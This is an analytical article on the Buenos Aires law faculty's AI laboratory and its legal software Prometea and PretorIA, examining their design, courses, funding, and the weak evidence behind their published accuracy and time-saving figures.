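# UBA IALAB: the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Buenos Aires law faculty

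## The laboratory, its director and its courses

UBA IALAB is the Laboratory of Innovation and Artificial Intelligence at the law faculty of the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA), a public university in Argentina's capital. Its lawyers and programmers write software for courts and public offices, teach courses on AI and law, and publish on how states should use and regulate the technology. Juan Gustavo Corvalán, a lawyer with a doctorate in legal sciences, directs the lab. The lab's best-known product is Prometea, which it began building with the Buenos Aires city prosecutors in 2017. Prometea finds, classifies and drafts legal documents and predicts how routine cases will end.

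It is unclear when or by what act the faculty created the laboratory. It existed by 2020, when Corvalán (2020) gave his title as co-director in *Prometea*, an article for a digital law journal. It was probably already teaching in 2019. UBA-IALAB's *Programa de Actualización en Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, an undated flyer for the second edition of its postgraduate programme, links to a course outline that the laboratory apparently put on its website in March 2020, so the first edition probably ran the year before.

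Corvalán's title of co-director implies at least one other director, but his byline lists nobody else. By 2025 the faculty called him director. The Facultad de Derecho de la UBA's annual report, *Informe de gestión 2025* (2025), uses that title, and the vice-dean, Silvia Nonna, used it before the faculty's governing council on 1 July 2025, according to the minutes in the Facultad de Derecho de la UBA's *Acta N° 54* (2025).

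It is also unclear whether the laboratory is funded by the faculty's budget, by agreements with the courts and agencies that use its software, or both. At the same council meeting, Nonna spoke of a critical budget situation that had lasted several years at the public university. The source of funding matters when interpreting the laboratory's results, because clients who pay for a system have a reason to test it, while dependence on their payments would give the laboratory a reason to report success.

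### A prosecutor at the head of the laboratory

The 2020 article also lists Corvalán as the city's deputy attorney general for administrative and tax matters, a senior position in the Ministerio Público Fiscal, the city prosecutors' office.

Buenos Aires has its own courts, and the prosecutors work in two branches of them. In the criminal branch, which also handles minor offences such as drink-driving, they investigate and bring charges. The administrative and tax branch hears disputes between residents and the city government, such as a homeless family's request for housing or the city's claim for an unpaid tax. In disputes like the housing one, the prosecutor writes a legal opinion (*dictamen*) after reading the file, proposing how the court should resolve the case, and doesn't accuse anyone. The judges can decide otherwise. Many of these cases are so similar that a new opinion often repeats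 the reasoning and much of the wording of an old one, which makes the legal opinion an obvious candidate for automation.

Corvalán's post as deputy attorney general covers this administrative and tax branch. He therefore led both Prometea's developer, alone or with a co-director, and one of the system's main users. He describes designing Prometea as joint work between AI specialists and the technical team of the organisation that wants the system. Such work presumably goes faster when one person can give access to the files, assign the staff and order a trial of the system.

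The drawback is that the project had no independent customer. When a court buys software from a company, somebody at the court can report that it does not work and lose nothing, but Corvalán, the senior official on the user's side in Buenos Aires, would have been reporting the failure of his own project. Figures from the laboratory and from his part of the prosecutors' office are therefore not two independent sources, though this does not make the published results wrong.

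Accounts of who built Prometea also differ a little. Corvalán says it was created in both the laboratory and the prosecutors' office. La Nación, the Buenos Aires daily, credited only the laboratory's programmers and lawyers in its introduction to a podcast episode in which the presenters tried the system with Corvalán.

The overlap continued beyond the early years. The *Diploma in advanced legaltech*, a course starting on 20 April 2027 at Universidad Austral, a private Argentine university, still lists Corvalán as both deputy attorney general of the city and director of the laboratory.

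### Written rules, learned rules and generated text

The laboratory works on three kinds of software, and much of the writing about Prometea is hard to judge without telling them apart.

A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote. For example, it might label a file "housing" and open the matching template if the file contains the words "housing subsidy" and the defendant is the city. Anyone who can read the instructions can see why the software did what it did, but the programmers must foresee every case. A ruling that describes the same subsidy in other words gets no label, or the wrong one, until somebody adds a rule for it. "Expert system" is an older name for such software, usually applied to a larger set of rules that captures what a specialist knows.

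In supervised machine learning, software derives rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. People first mark each ruling in a set of old ones, for instance as "claim granted" or "claim rejected". The software then finds which features of the text tend to go with each mark and uses them to classify unmarked rulings. It can catch patterns that a programmer would have missed, but it also reproduces any mistakes in the marking and does badly on cases unlike those in the set. Some of these methods produce a black box, a system whose route from input to result cannot be traced or explained. Others, such as a short decision tree, are easy to follow.

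Generative AI, of which ChatGPT is the best-known example, produces text or other content in response to instructions in ordinary language. Unlike a template, which inserts names and dates into fixed paragraphs, it writes new paragraphs each time. It can therefore summarise a file or redraft an argument that its programmers did not anticipate. It can also cite nonexistent judgments in well-written legal prose, so a lawyer has to check its citations.

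Prometea predates the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2020 Corvalán described Prometea as an expert system that also used supervised machine learning, and said it contained no black boxes. The laboratory later turned to generative models, and its 2020 claims about Prometea's traceability do not apply to them.

### The postgraduate programme

The laboratory's main course has been the *Programa de Actualización en Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, a postgraduate "updating programme" on AI and law. UBA-IALAB's flyer for the second edition advertised it as the only postgraduate course in Spanish-speaking America devoted entirely to the effects of AI on law, a claim that is hard to check now. Corvalán directed the course, with Cecilia Danesi and Matías Puig as deputy directors. The teachers included lawyers, judges, programmers, engineers, economists, psychologists and physicians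 from Argentina, Chile, Brazil, Colombia and other countries. Classes met on Zoom, starting in April or May, probably in 2020. The organisers promoted them as something like a television series and offered students a chatbot for their questions.

A syllabus from the Facultad de Derecho de la UBA, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, sets out the programme's contents. The programme was open to lawyers, judges, officials, company managers and programmers of any age and rank, and to people from other professions who wanted to understand the legal side. Its stated aim was to train a new kind of lawyer who joins teams that design, develop or audit AI systems.

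The course began with the technical basics: what an algorithm is, how supervised and unsupervised learning differ, and how a "white box" differs from a "black box". It then covered human rights law, followed by many applied subjects. Students looked at data protection and the sale of digital profiles, discrimination in automated recruitment, facial recognition in Buenos Aires, and court rulings on the platform companies Uber, Rappi and Glovo. One module dealt with chatbots, including the companion app Replika, and another with medicine. The last part covered courts and public administration, and its readings included Canada's directive on automated decisions and the Council of Europe's charter on AI in judicial systems. Most of the applied modules ended with a unit on the pandemic, on topics such as the privacy of contact-tracing apps or how courts could keep working from home.

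To pass, a student had to attend 75% of the classes and hand in an innovation project of up to 20 pages, with at most seven slides and a two-page summary. The project had to propose a solution to a real problem.

Prometea appears throughout the programme. The justice module analysed its predictions in traffic accident claims and administrative cases, its introduction at the city prosecutors' office, and its use at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and Colombia's Constitutional Court. The units on criminal investigation and on courts during COVID-19 also covered it. The faculty told students to use the "Prometea experience", the publications about it, and the laboratory's strategic plan as their guide for the final project.

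It is normal for a laboratory to teach from its own work, and few other Latin American court systems of the time would have offered as much material. The programme also covered the case against prediction, using COMPAS, the American software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the critical investigation of it by the news organisation ProPublica. But it took its cautionary example from abroad and presented the laboratory's own work as the model to follow. Graduates who went back to a court or ministry would have known Prometea chiefly through its makers, which may help explain why its reputation spread so widely.

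It is not clear how many people have taken the programme. One graduate, a lawyer with a postgraduate qualification in AI and law from the UBA faculty, is on the staff of a diploma at UMSA, another Argentine university. The 90-hour diploma, *Diplomatura en derecho 5.0 transformacion digital de la abogacia* (2026), covers the digital transformation of legal practice and ran from April to September 2026.

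### Judges, officials and professors

Judges and officials were among the intended students from the start, and public bodies helped with publicity. The judiciary of Jujuy, a province in north-west Argentina, posted the flyer on its website, and the transparency institute of the State of Mexico posted the syllabus on its own. Enrolment from the courts is uncertain, as is enrolment in general.

More recently the laboratory has worked with courts on AI tools. Its partner is JUFEJUS, the board that brings together the high courts of Argentina's provinces and of the city of Buenos Aires. Their *Resultados Preliminares del Programa Piloto de Uso Estratégico y Responsable de IA* (March 2025) reports on a joint pilot. The pilot was meant to evaluate whether responsible use of generative AI could make court work better and more efficient, and to extend the partners' earlier tests. Through JUFEJUS,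 the laboratory can reach courts well beyond the capital, where Corvalán holds no office.

The laboratory provides only part of the AI training inside the faculty. On 25 June 2025 Corvalán and the dean, Leandro Vergara, spoke at an event on generative AI in university teaching, research and assessment. They discussed custom versions of ChatGPT, the similar "Gems" in Google's Gemini, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies. Three weeks later Vergara told the council that courses for professors would follow soon, according to the minutes in the Facultad de Derecho de la UBA's *Acta N° 55* (2025). The courses took place on 26 August, 9 September and 2 October, but the faculty's annual report credits CITEP, the university's centre for technology and pedagogy, with designing and teaching them.

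Other teachers at the faculty also offer courses on AI, so an AI course there is not necessarily run by the laboratory. In 2025 the faculty offered a course on AI and human rights, with sessions on public administration and the courts, and directed enquiries to a different centre (Facultad de Derecho de la UBA, 2025). The 2026 programme included *Curso intensivo de Derecho Probatorio en tiempos de inteligencia artificial* (Facultad de Derecho de la UBA, 2026), a week-long course in July on the law of evidence under Osvaldo Gozaíni and colleagues. In October María Delia Pereiro de Grigaravicius was due to teach *Responsabilidad Civil derivada de la Inteligencia Artificial Generativa y Agéntica* (Facultad de Derecho de la UBA, 2026), a 16-hour course on liability for harm from generative AI and from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

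Corvalán also continued to teach. UNAB's *Bases postulacion IA y Nuevas Tecnologias 2026* (2026), a call for applications from a Chilean university, offered a week of in-person classes at UBA from 12 to 16 October 2026. It listed AI and law, taught by Corvalán, as the first subject and gender and technology as the second. It is uncertain whether the laboratory's full postgraduate programme ran in 2025 or 2026.

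### Córdoba

The laboratory has also become something of a reference point for other Argentine law schools. The clearest case is the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba, whose law faculty set up its own legal innovation laboratory, the i-Lab, on 8 October 2025. In this case the founding resolution is public. Signed by the dean, Carlos Toselli, it places the i-Lab under one of the faculty's secretariats, provides for a coordinator and makes AI, data science and entrepreneurship its main themes for the first year.

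The annex to that resolution, Universidad Nacional de Córdoba's *Laboratorio de Innovacion Juridica* (2025), lists joint action with "la IALAB UBA" among the i-Lab's specific aims, along with cooperation with Córdoba's own innovation offices. This aim expresses the Córdoba faculty's intent and does not commit the Buenos Aires laboratory to anything.

The required reading for a course at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba includes Corvalán's 2018 book on law, AI and technology, his later treatise, and *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

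## Prometea at the Buenos Aires prosecutors' office: design, tests and criticism

At the prosecutors' office, Prometea mainly wrote first drafts of legal opinions in routine cases. Before the system arrived, the administrative and tax branch handled about 130 cases a month, and staff wrote each opinion from scratch even when the result was obvious. These details come from Apolitical's *Prometea*, an undated case study on a website for public servants. The study's writers used AI to produce it, so it needs some caution. It also reports that the office listed 169 of its activities and judged that Prometea could do 54 alone, 41 in part and 74 not at all.

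### From case number to draft opinion

Suppose a homeless family has sued the city for housing, a judge has ruled, and the file reaches the prosecutor for an opinion before a higher court reviews the ruling. Someone in the office enters the case number into Prometea by keyboard or voice. Best Practice AI, a catalogue of business uses of AI, quotes a report of an early demonstration in which Ignacio Raffa read five digits into a phone and, seconds later, the app produced a draft on a public housing case with the office's letterhead.

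The number is enough because the courts keep their rulings on digital portals. According to Corvalán, Prometea searches more than 300,000 documents there for the lower courts' rulings in the case and compares them with its own database of past cases. When it finds a match, it proposes the same solution that the office proposed in the earlier case, all in under 20 seconds. The prosecutor then answers a few questions about the matter, and the software uses the answers to assemble a draft. Finally, the prosecutor reads the draft on screen, corrects it and decides whether to adopt it.

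The software finds the old case that looks most like the new one and copies the result. It does not weigh the family's arguments, so the word "prediction" somewhat overstates what it does.

To build the database, the team started with more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the office's earlier legal opinions, which it grouped by topic and subtopic. Several later accounts give a much bigger training set. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina*, a 2025 survey of AI in the country's justice system, says the developers trained the tool on 300,000 scanned documents, including 2,000 rulings. Corvalán's article describes the 300,000 documents as the collection that Prometea searches. The grouped judgments and opinions come to little more than 1% of that number, and they seem the better guide to the size of the training set.

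Much of the learning concerned keywords, which in Prometea are any strings of characters that recur in documents of one kind, such as rulings that grant a claim. The software suggests candidates, and a lawyer who knows the documents accepts, improves or rejects each one. The team then runs the system again and checks the results. Corvalán calls this "keyword refinement" and compares it to ping-pong. For example, a phrase like "housing subsidy" might be too broad because it appears in rulings for and against the family, while a longer phrase from the judge's order might separate the two.

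This method is the basis of the claim that Prometea offers "prediction without black boxes". Corvalán says that a person can trace each of its algorithms step by step. In the version for traffic cases, the chatbot displays the main patterns behind each answer, such as the victim being at fault. The claim is believable for a system built on keywords, and being traceable is a real advantage over many statistical models. But the article also mentions clustering, in which software groups similar documents by itself, and topic models, which infer a document's themes from its vocabulary. A lawyer would find these harder to follow than a list of phrases. Also, a visible keyword explains why the software picked an old case, but the prosecutor still has to decide whether that case was resolved correctly.

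### How much time it saved

The best-known speed figures are also Corvalán's. With Prometea, the office could prepare 1,000 housing opinions in 45 days instead of 174. In tax enforcement, Prometea could produce 1,440 rulings a month ordering the sale of a debtor's property, compared with 255 under the existing batch system. The article gives no method for either figure, and omits how many documents the office timed and whether the times included a prosecutor's reading of the draft.

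The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region, published a report on Prometea by Estevez, Linares and Fillottrani in 2020. A summary on the website of a UNESCO chair at Argentina's Universidad Nacional del Sur gives three of its results, again without saying how anyone measured them:

| Task | Before | With Prometea |
|---|---|---|
| Public tender | 90 minutes | 1 minute |
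| Request to send a case to trial | 167 days | 38 days |
| Housing case in which a third party is summoned | 190 days | 42 days |

These figures are close to Corvalán's but not identical. For a tender document, for example, he puts the manual time at two hours. The Bank is an outside publisher, but it is unclear whether its authors timed anything themselves or used the office's figures. The Inter-American Development Bank also lists Prometea in an online directory of AI projects, with a description that repeats the laboratory's wording almost exactly.

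The Bank's day counts in the middle row of the table may well refer to batches of 1,000 documents, as Corvalán's do. If so, 38 days is the time the office took to draft a batch, not the time it took to complete a trial. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice and Apolitical both present the row as the time needed to resolve a case that goes to trial. Such a reduction would be extraordinary for a drafting tool, which cannot shorten hearings or make witnesses appear.

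Another popular claim is that Prometea raised the office's output from 130 to 490 cases a month, or by almost 300%. This may be the housing figure converted to a monthly rate. At 22 working days a month, 1,000 opinions in 174 days is about 126 a month, and 1,000 in 45 days is about 489. If so, the 490 figure measures drafting speed, not how many cases the office closed.

The office used Prometea in 658 cases between 2017 and 2020, according to a paper on AI in the justice system by CIPPEC (2026), an Argentine think tank, which cites a 2022 report by the OECD and CAF, a regional development bank. The cases covered housing, labour disputes and the rights of people with disabilities. At 490 cases a month, 658 cases would be about six weeks' work. The count may leave out some kinds of case, such as drink-driving, but it is also hard to reconcile with an office that had nearly quadrupled its output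 for years. Prometea probably did make drafting much faster, but nobody seems to have published how much time it saved the office overall.

### What lies behind the 96%

Corvalán's article says that Prometea finds the solution to a case with a 96% success rate. It applies the figure to disputes over housing, education and work, but gives no number of cases and does not define success. Only Apolitical explains the figure, saying that in the office's own proof of concept, the system's proposal matched what a human expert would have proposed about 96% of the time.

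If that is right, the 96% measures agreement with a colleague, not with the judge's eventual decision. Many readers have understood it differently. A student post for the University of Miami's *Inter-American Law Review* reports that Prometea predicts court rulings with 96% accuracy, and the Oxford survey makes a similar claim about case outcomes. CIPPEC gives 90%, with no more detail about the test.

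Even as a measure of agreement, the figure is hard to interpret without a base rate. If the office recommended the same result in 19 of every 20 housing cases, a rule that always proposed that result, regardless of the facts of the case, would agree with the expert 95% of the time. The actual proportion is unknown.

### The traffic-accident tests

The article does give both results and base rates for one kind of case, claims for compensation after traffic accidents. These tests took place in civil courts, not at the prosecutors' office. A defendant has to pay only if there is a causal link between their conduct and the harm. The link is broken if the real cause was the victim, a third person or an event beyond anyone's control. Prometea had to determine whether the link was broken.

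The software did so from the first court's judgment, which would normally state the judge's own view of the causal link. It therefore had to recognise a conclusion already in the text, which is easier than predicting a result from the parties' claims. That could still help an appeal court sort its files.

The developers worked with 400 first-instance judgments. They used a first sample to find patterns and write the program, which scored 81.4% in its first test. They then analysed more judgments, refined the keywords and reached 96.5%, or 83 correct answers out of 86. In a live trial on 18 randomly chosen judgments in the Province of Buenos Aires, Prometea took four minutes and got 17 right (94.4%). In the final test, on 258 judgments from the city of Buenos Aires, a separate jurisdiction, the score fell to 73.3%.

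Corvalán also reports that the link was intact in 84.8% of the 400 files, in 70.9% of those from the province and in 90.7% of traffic cases in the city. Readers can use these figures to compare Prometea with a rule that always answers "not broken".

| Test | Prometea | Always answering "not broken" |
|---|---|---|
| 86 judgments, after refinement | 83 correct (96.5%) | about 61 (70.9%), if they came from the province |
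| Live trial, the 16 traffic cases | 15 correct (93.8%) | 15 or 16 |
| 258 city judgments | about 189 correct (73.3%) | about 234 (90.7%), if they were typical |

The live trial is the weakest of these as evidence. Two of the 17 successes were files unrelated to traffic, which Prometea correctly passed to a person without making a prediction. In the other 15, it answered that the link was not broken. The article's wording leaves it unclear which answer Prometea gave in the one failure, but the fixed rule would have done at least as well either way. At the province's average rate, 16 cases would include four or five broken links. The trial had at most one, so it could hardly show whether Prometea can find them.

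In the city, Prometea did clearly worse than the fixed rule. If 90.7% of the 258 judgments had an intact link, only about 24 had a broken one. Prometea made about 69 mistakes, so at least 45 of them were on judgments with an intact link. A court relying on these answers would have had reason to doubt dozens of sound claims.

Corvalán calls the 73.3% very positive because the team had not trained Prometea on judgments from the city, and expects more than 90% after retraining. The reason is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that the 400 training judgments came mainly from the province and the city. The fixed rule already reaches 90%, so the city would need a different measure, such as the share of broken links the system finds and the number of false alarms it raises.

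The remaining result, 83 out of 86, is by far the best and well above that of the fixed rule. It would be impressive if the developers had never used those judgments, but the article does not say whether they kept the 86 out of the refinement. If they chose keywords partly by looking at these judgments, the score mostly shows that the keywords fit the texts they came from.

According to the article, the first test covered all 400 judgments, but no whole number of correct answers out of 400 gives 81.4%. Seventy out of 86 does, and the province's 70.9% is 61 out of 86. The team seems to have tested the same 86 provincial judgments before and after refinement. If so, it knew about the 16 early mistakes while it was improving the keywords. This is an inference from rounded percentages and might be wrong. The drop to 73.3% on new material fits it, but differences in how judges in the two jurisdictions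 write could also explain the drop.

The article's conclusion adds to the confusion by attributing the 94.4% to the city of Buenos Aires. That figure came from the live trial, which took place in the province. The city's result was 73.3%.

### Objections and the laboratory's replies

Human review is the main safeguard in Prometea's design and the easiest to skip. A prosecutor with a pile of files and a well-written draft for each may sign without reading. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that prosecutors must review Prometea's output but need not declare that they used it. According to a report quoted by Best Practice AI, prosecutors approved all of the first 33 drafts. The drafts may have been good, since the office had picked its most predictable cases, but prosecutors who signed without reading would also have approved all 33. Corvalán answers that people control every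 prediction and that software cannot take over a court's authority to decide. This rule is clear enough, and the office could check whether prosecutors follow it by logging how long each draft stays open and how much the prosecutor changes. There is no sign that it has published such data.

Prometea may also repeat old mistakes. If the office used to misread a housing law in a certain type of case, the matching opinions contain the error, and the system will propose it again for the next family. An agreement test would not catch this, because the expert may misread the law in the same way. Corvalán sees the reliance on earlier opinions as a benefit, because treating similar cases alike serves equality before the law and makes decisions more predictable. He has a point, since two families in the same position should not get different opinions because different people handled their files. But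 consistency is only worth having if the earlier opinions were right. Traceability helps a reviewer find and remove a bad precedent, but someone still has to look for it.

So far nobody outside the project appears to have published a test of Prometea's accuracy. Most of the figures come from Corvalán, who led both the laboratory and the branch that used the system. He again answers worries about hidden errors by saying that the algorithms are traceable, and he lists the United Nations, the Organization of American States and the University of Oxford among the bodies to which the team presented Prometea or with which it worked. Presentations are not audits, however, and people can trace the algorithms only if they have access to the software. Access may be difficult because, according to his article, the software and its data sit on a server outside the organisation that uses them. The Oxford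 survey credits the build to a private company, ZTZ Tech Group, which Corvalán's article does not mention. The problem extends beyond Prometea. In October, Dergarabedian (2026) reported in *La IA llega a los tribunales argentinos sin reglas claras de auditoría* that AI was reaching Argentine courts without clear rules for auditing it.

The laboratory promoted Prometea as AI from the start. *La primera inteligencia artificial predictiva al servicio de la Justicia* (Corvalán, 2017) presents it as the first predictive AI in the service of justice. A sceptic could describe much of Prometea as a keyword search attached to a set of templates, with a chatbot in front. Corvalán replies that it combines an expert system with supervised machine learning and clustering, all of which computer scientists have long counted as AI. In his 2020 article, he also concedes, drawing on a United Nations report,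 that the term can mislead people into thinking that machines reason as humans do. The dispute is partly about words, but it also has a practical side, because an official who hears "predictive AI" may expect more than a system that finds the most similar past case, and may check its drafts less carefully.

### From Prometea to ChatGPT

Prometea's dependence on hand-refined patterns also limited its growth. According to CIPPEC, each extension to a new category of case required retraining and intensive adjustment, which raised doubts about whether the system could scale. The traffic tests showed this difficulty on a small scale, as performance fell by 23 percentage points when the same legal question was moved to a neighbouring jurisdiction. CIPPEC concludes that such a project depends less on the tool than on whether the institution can document, supervise, evaluate and recalibrate it.

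In May 2024 the office began to use ChatGPT in some public employment cases about pay. *Courts in Buenos Aires are using ChatGPT to draft rulings*, a 2024 article by Mendizabal in the technology magazine Rest of World, describes how staff upload the case documents and ChatGPT suggests a category from a catalogue of templates and writes a draft. In the office's own studies, drafting time fell from an hour to about ten minutes, but the office had used the method in only 20 cases. Corvalán told Mendizabal that legal professionals had "become editors".

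A general model does not need a new set of keywords for every type of dispute, which solves much of the scaling problem. But the office loses traceability, which was the best argument for Prometea. CIPPEC notes that the newer tools are more versatile but harder to control for precision, traceability and consistency. Lucas Barreiro, a data protection lawyer, warned Mendizabal that sharing sensitive information with such a tool could have considerable legal consequences. Pay disputes may be a sensible place to start in that respect, since their files probably contain less intimate material than housing or disability files.

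The replacement was gradual. In November 2024, *ChatGPT enters Buenos Aires courts in legal tech push* (Cohen, 2024) reported that Prometea was still used for sensitive cases involving gender and domestic violence. In 2025, the Oxford survey still described Prometea as in use, mainly for traffic violations and basic legal opinions, but this may be out of date because the survey repeated the count of 33 approved drafts from the system's early days. CIPPEC's April 2026 paper relies on the 2024 reporting for the move to ChatGPT. It is unclear whether the office still uses Prometea at all in late 2026.

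## Prometea abroad: Colombia's Constitutional Court and the Inter-American Court

The laboratory's best-documented foreign project is in Colombia, where it worked with the Constitutional Court from 2018. The project began as a trial of Prometea and produced a different system, PretorIA, which labels decisions but does not make predictions. Corvalán reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights uses Prometea for some of its paperwork.

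### One review for every 1,500 files

In Colombia, anyone can ask a judge for immediate protection of a fundamental right by filing a *tutela*. A patient might file one to get a treatment that a health insurer has refused. Any judge can hear the case and has ten days to decide it. Once the case and any appeal are over, the file goes to the Constitutional Court, which chooses whether to review the ruling.

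Colombia's Constitutional Court reviews very few of the files it receives. *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) reports that the court received 620,242 files in 2019, about 12,000 a week, and issued 404 review decisions. That is roughly one decision for every 1,500 files, although a decision can cover several cases. The paper, written for Dejusticia, a Colombian research centre on law and human rights, is the main outside account of the project. It draws on agreements, the court's replies to information requests and an interview with its secretary general and technical staff.

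The load has grown since then. The court's president, Paola Meneses, put it at 5,000 tutelas a day in early 2026, up from about 2,400 in 2019, according to *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026), an article in the magazine of Universidad del Rosario, a private university in Bogotá.

Each month two of the court's justices, drawn by lot, choose the cases for review. They can't read everything, so law students on placement go through the rulings and write short summaries, from which the staff preselect cases. Citizens can also ask the justices to consider a particular file, but nobody has a right to a review or can appeal against the choice. In 2015, after a scandal in which a justice allegedly took bribes to influence the selection, the court adopted more detailed rules and a list of criteria, such as a new legal question or an urgent need to protect someone.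 Software that found the rulings meeting those criteria could therefore improve public trust as well as reduce the workload.

### The three-month trial

In September 2018 Corvalán spoke at an event at the Universidad del Rosario, alongside the Constitutional Court's secretary general, Martha Sáchica, and Grenfieth Sierra Cadena, a law professor at the university. Around that time, the tall stacks of tutela files in the court's corridors came up in conversation, and Corvalán asked to see them. The university paid for him and an engineer from the laboratory to visit.

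In mid-November the court, the university and the Argentine team signed a memorandum for a proof of concept, a small trial to see whether Prometea could help. The memorandum's title names the Buenos Aires prosecutors' office as the Argentine party, but Saavedra and Upegui say it was the laboratory. Corvalán held senior posts at both the office and the laboratory.

The trial dealt with health cases and ended in January 2019. By the laboratory's account, Prometea read 2,016 rulings in under two minutes and picked out 32 as priorities, a task that would have taken a person 96 working days. In his 2020 article, Corvalán extended this claim to the court as a whole, writing that the time it spent selecting urgent cases fell from 96 days to 2 minutes.

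The trial can't support that version. Spending 96 eight-hour days on 2,016 rulings works out to about 23 minutes each, a believable pace for one careful reader. But the court has many readers and selects cases in monthly rounds, so it never took 96 days over such a batch. By Corvalán's figure of 2,700 tutelas a day, the sample was less than one day's intake. The two-minute figure also excludes the human check that he says accompanied the work. At the same reading speed, a person would need about 12 hours just to read the 32 suggested rulings.

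It is also unclear whether Prometea selected the right 32 cases. To find out, somebody would have had to read at least a sample of the other 1,984 and count the urgent cases that Prometea had missed.

The court described the trial much more modestly. In its management report for 2018–2019, which Saavedra and Upegui quote, it listed lessons about the poor quality of its data, the difficulty of reading natural language, intellectual property in the code, and variables that might introduce bias. It also saw a need to coordinate its technology projects. The quoted passage does not mention any time savings.

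### Publicity ahead of the work

By March 2019 the court had completed one trial and had not decided to build anything, but public statements made the project sound further along. The Universidad del Rosario had invited people to see the court's first artificial intelligence system at the February presentation of the results. In Argentina, the laboratory announced an "unprecedented tool" that combined AI, automation and blockchain, a shared digital ledger. In March Sierra Cadena told a Colombian legal newspaper that the court was the first supreme court to actively apply Prometea.

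Academics and campaigners asked how the court had chosen Prometea and what the system would do. The Universidad de los Andes' *Herramientas digitales al servicio de la justicia en Colombia* (2021), the notes of a forum held on 12 March, lists Sierra Cadena as co-director of the Prometea project in Colombia and includes airing concerns about the pilot among the forum's aims. In July 2019, Dejusticia, other civil society organisations and a number of professors held a workshop at the court.

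Saavedra and Upegui explain the confusion fairly generously, saying that the team had demonstrated a finished Argentine product, with its own screens and functions, and the audience took it for the court's new system. They are more critical of the laboratory's website, which in 2020 still credited PretorIA with suggesting 32 priority cases out of 2,016, a result from the Prometea trial. They think somebody had probably just replaced the old name with the new one. They consider this the most serious of the errors because it describes a system that selects cases itself, when the court had asked for one that helps people select them.

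### Five teams and a private sponsor

After the trial, the court's full bench wanted to look at alternatives. The court also needed money, since it has no funds of its own and depends on the judiciary's central budget.

Both came through an alliance for innovation in the justice system, which the Universidad del Rosario had started with private-sector backing. The alliance invited five teams (MIT, New York University, Eyss, Aidragon and the laboratory) to propose ways of improving tutela review, and chose the laboratory. The university told Dejusticia that the reasons were the proposal's technical approach, cost and schedule, the team's experience, and the team's knowledge of the court from the earlier pilot.

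That last reason gave the laboratory an advantage that no rival could match. The university had also paid for Corvalán's first visit and signed the memorandum with his team, so it was not a neutral host. The laboratory's proposal may still have been the best, but it is hard to tell because the other four do not appear to be public.

The court paid nothing for the software's development or use. In late 2019 the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce and the university signed an agreement worth 388 million Colombian pesos, which also covered a workshop for judges run by a centre at MIT. The alliance donated a server worth $22,481. Its other contributors included the banks Bancolombia and Davivienda and the oil company Ecopetrol.

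Large companies may have an interest in which cases a constitutional court takes up, so the arrangement deserved some scrutiny. Saavedra and Upegui found that the sponsors were reasonably separated from the court. The sponsors dealt with the university and had no say in the design, while the court defined its needs and did not handle the money.

Development of PretorIA began in October 2019, again with health cases. On 1 July 2020 the full bench decided to implement it, and on 27 July the court presented it to the public by video. The laboratory handed the system over in 15 sessions between July and October, covering the source code, the keywords and how to write new rules. The court set up its own team of two computer scientists and two statisticians to take charge of it. Saavedra and Upegui consider this one of the project's strengths because a court that can read and change its software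 depends less on the supplier.

### How PretorIA labels a health ruling

Suppose a judge refuses to order an insurer to pay for a nine-year-old girl's wheelchair, and the file reaches the Constitutional Court. PretorIA first fetches the ruling from the electronic filing system or, if it arrived on paper, from a scan. It then extracts the text, registers it and passes it to the classifier, its main component.

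The classifier checks the text against human-written rules. A rule for the label "minor" might match the phrase "under age" near the word for the claimant, but exclude the match if the judge is quoting an older case. Other rules would detect the refusal and the type of equipment. The court's technical staff told Dejusticia that a rule can combine several patterns, requiring some to be present and others to be absent.

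PretorIA stores the resulting labels in a database. Staff who open the girl's case see a list of its labels, which the court calls a summary although it contains no narrative. They can also search for every ruling with a certain combination of labels, or see how often a problem occurs across the country. A person still decides whether the case deserves review, and the court did not plan to reduce the number of law students.

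Sierra Cadena (2024), in *Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial en las Altas Cortes de Colombia*, says that the system had 33 criteria, on matters such as the judge's decision, the service requested, the claimant's state of health, and whether the claimant belonged to a specially protected group. Agreeing on them took more than 40 days, according to a passage by Corvalán that he quotes, partly because the developers had understood some criteria differently from the court. People then read and double-checked each sample ruling, which took 36 minutes on average and would take about 1,500 hours for the full sample of 2,500.

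This effort covered only health, the subject of about a quarter of the tutelas that the court received in 2022. Nearly half concerned the right to petition the authorities. Extending PretorIA to petition cases would require new criteria and more reading, much like the retraining that slowed Prometea's growth in Buenos Aires.

The sources disagree on whether PretorIA uses machine learning. Sierra Cadena says it does, and the laboratory called it "supervised machine learning" in a 2020 infographic. Saavedra and Upegui concluded that at the end of 2020 it was closer to a rule-based system. Their account is more convincing for the version the court received, because it rests on an interview with the people taking over the system and because several handover sessions dealt with writing classification rules. The developers may well have used statistical methods earlier to find candidate phrases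 in the sample.

### Checking the labels

The court planned to check PretorIA by having people label a fresh batch of rulings and comparing their labels with the software's. If the two differed too often on a criterion, the team could rewrite the rule or drop the label. The staff expected to repeat this process periodically as long as they used the method, since the court's priorities and judges' wording change. In December 2020 they were about to decide which labels were good enough to use.

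Saavedra and Upegui suggested testing whether PretorIA saved time by timing the law students' summaries with and without it, or by counting how many files the justices got through in a month. Either would have been a better test than the 96-day figure because it would have measured the court's actual work.

The only accuracy figures come from Sierra Cadena, who helped lead the project. He reports 92% reliability in the pilot and 80% in the implementation phase, and attributes the drop to the more complex criteria. He does not define reliability. The 80% could mean that PretorIA labelled 80% of rulings correctly on all 33 criteria, which would be excellent, or that 80% of individual labels were correct, which would leave six or seven wrong labels in an average ruling. As with Prometea's 96%, the figures are hard to interpret without base rates. The article by Corvalán that he cites for them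 dates from early 2018, before the Colombian trial began, so it can hardly be the source of the results.

Missed labels are more worrying than wrong ones. A student who opens a wrongly labelled file will probably notice the mistake, but if PretorIA misses the label "minor" on a child's file and the staff search by that label, nobody may ever open it. The old method also overlooked deserving cases, probably many, and a citizen can still ask the justices to look at a file. Even so, the periodic checks would need to include rulings that PretorIA left unlabelled.

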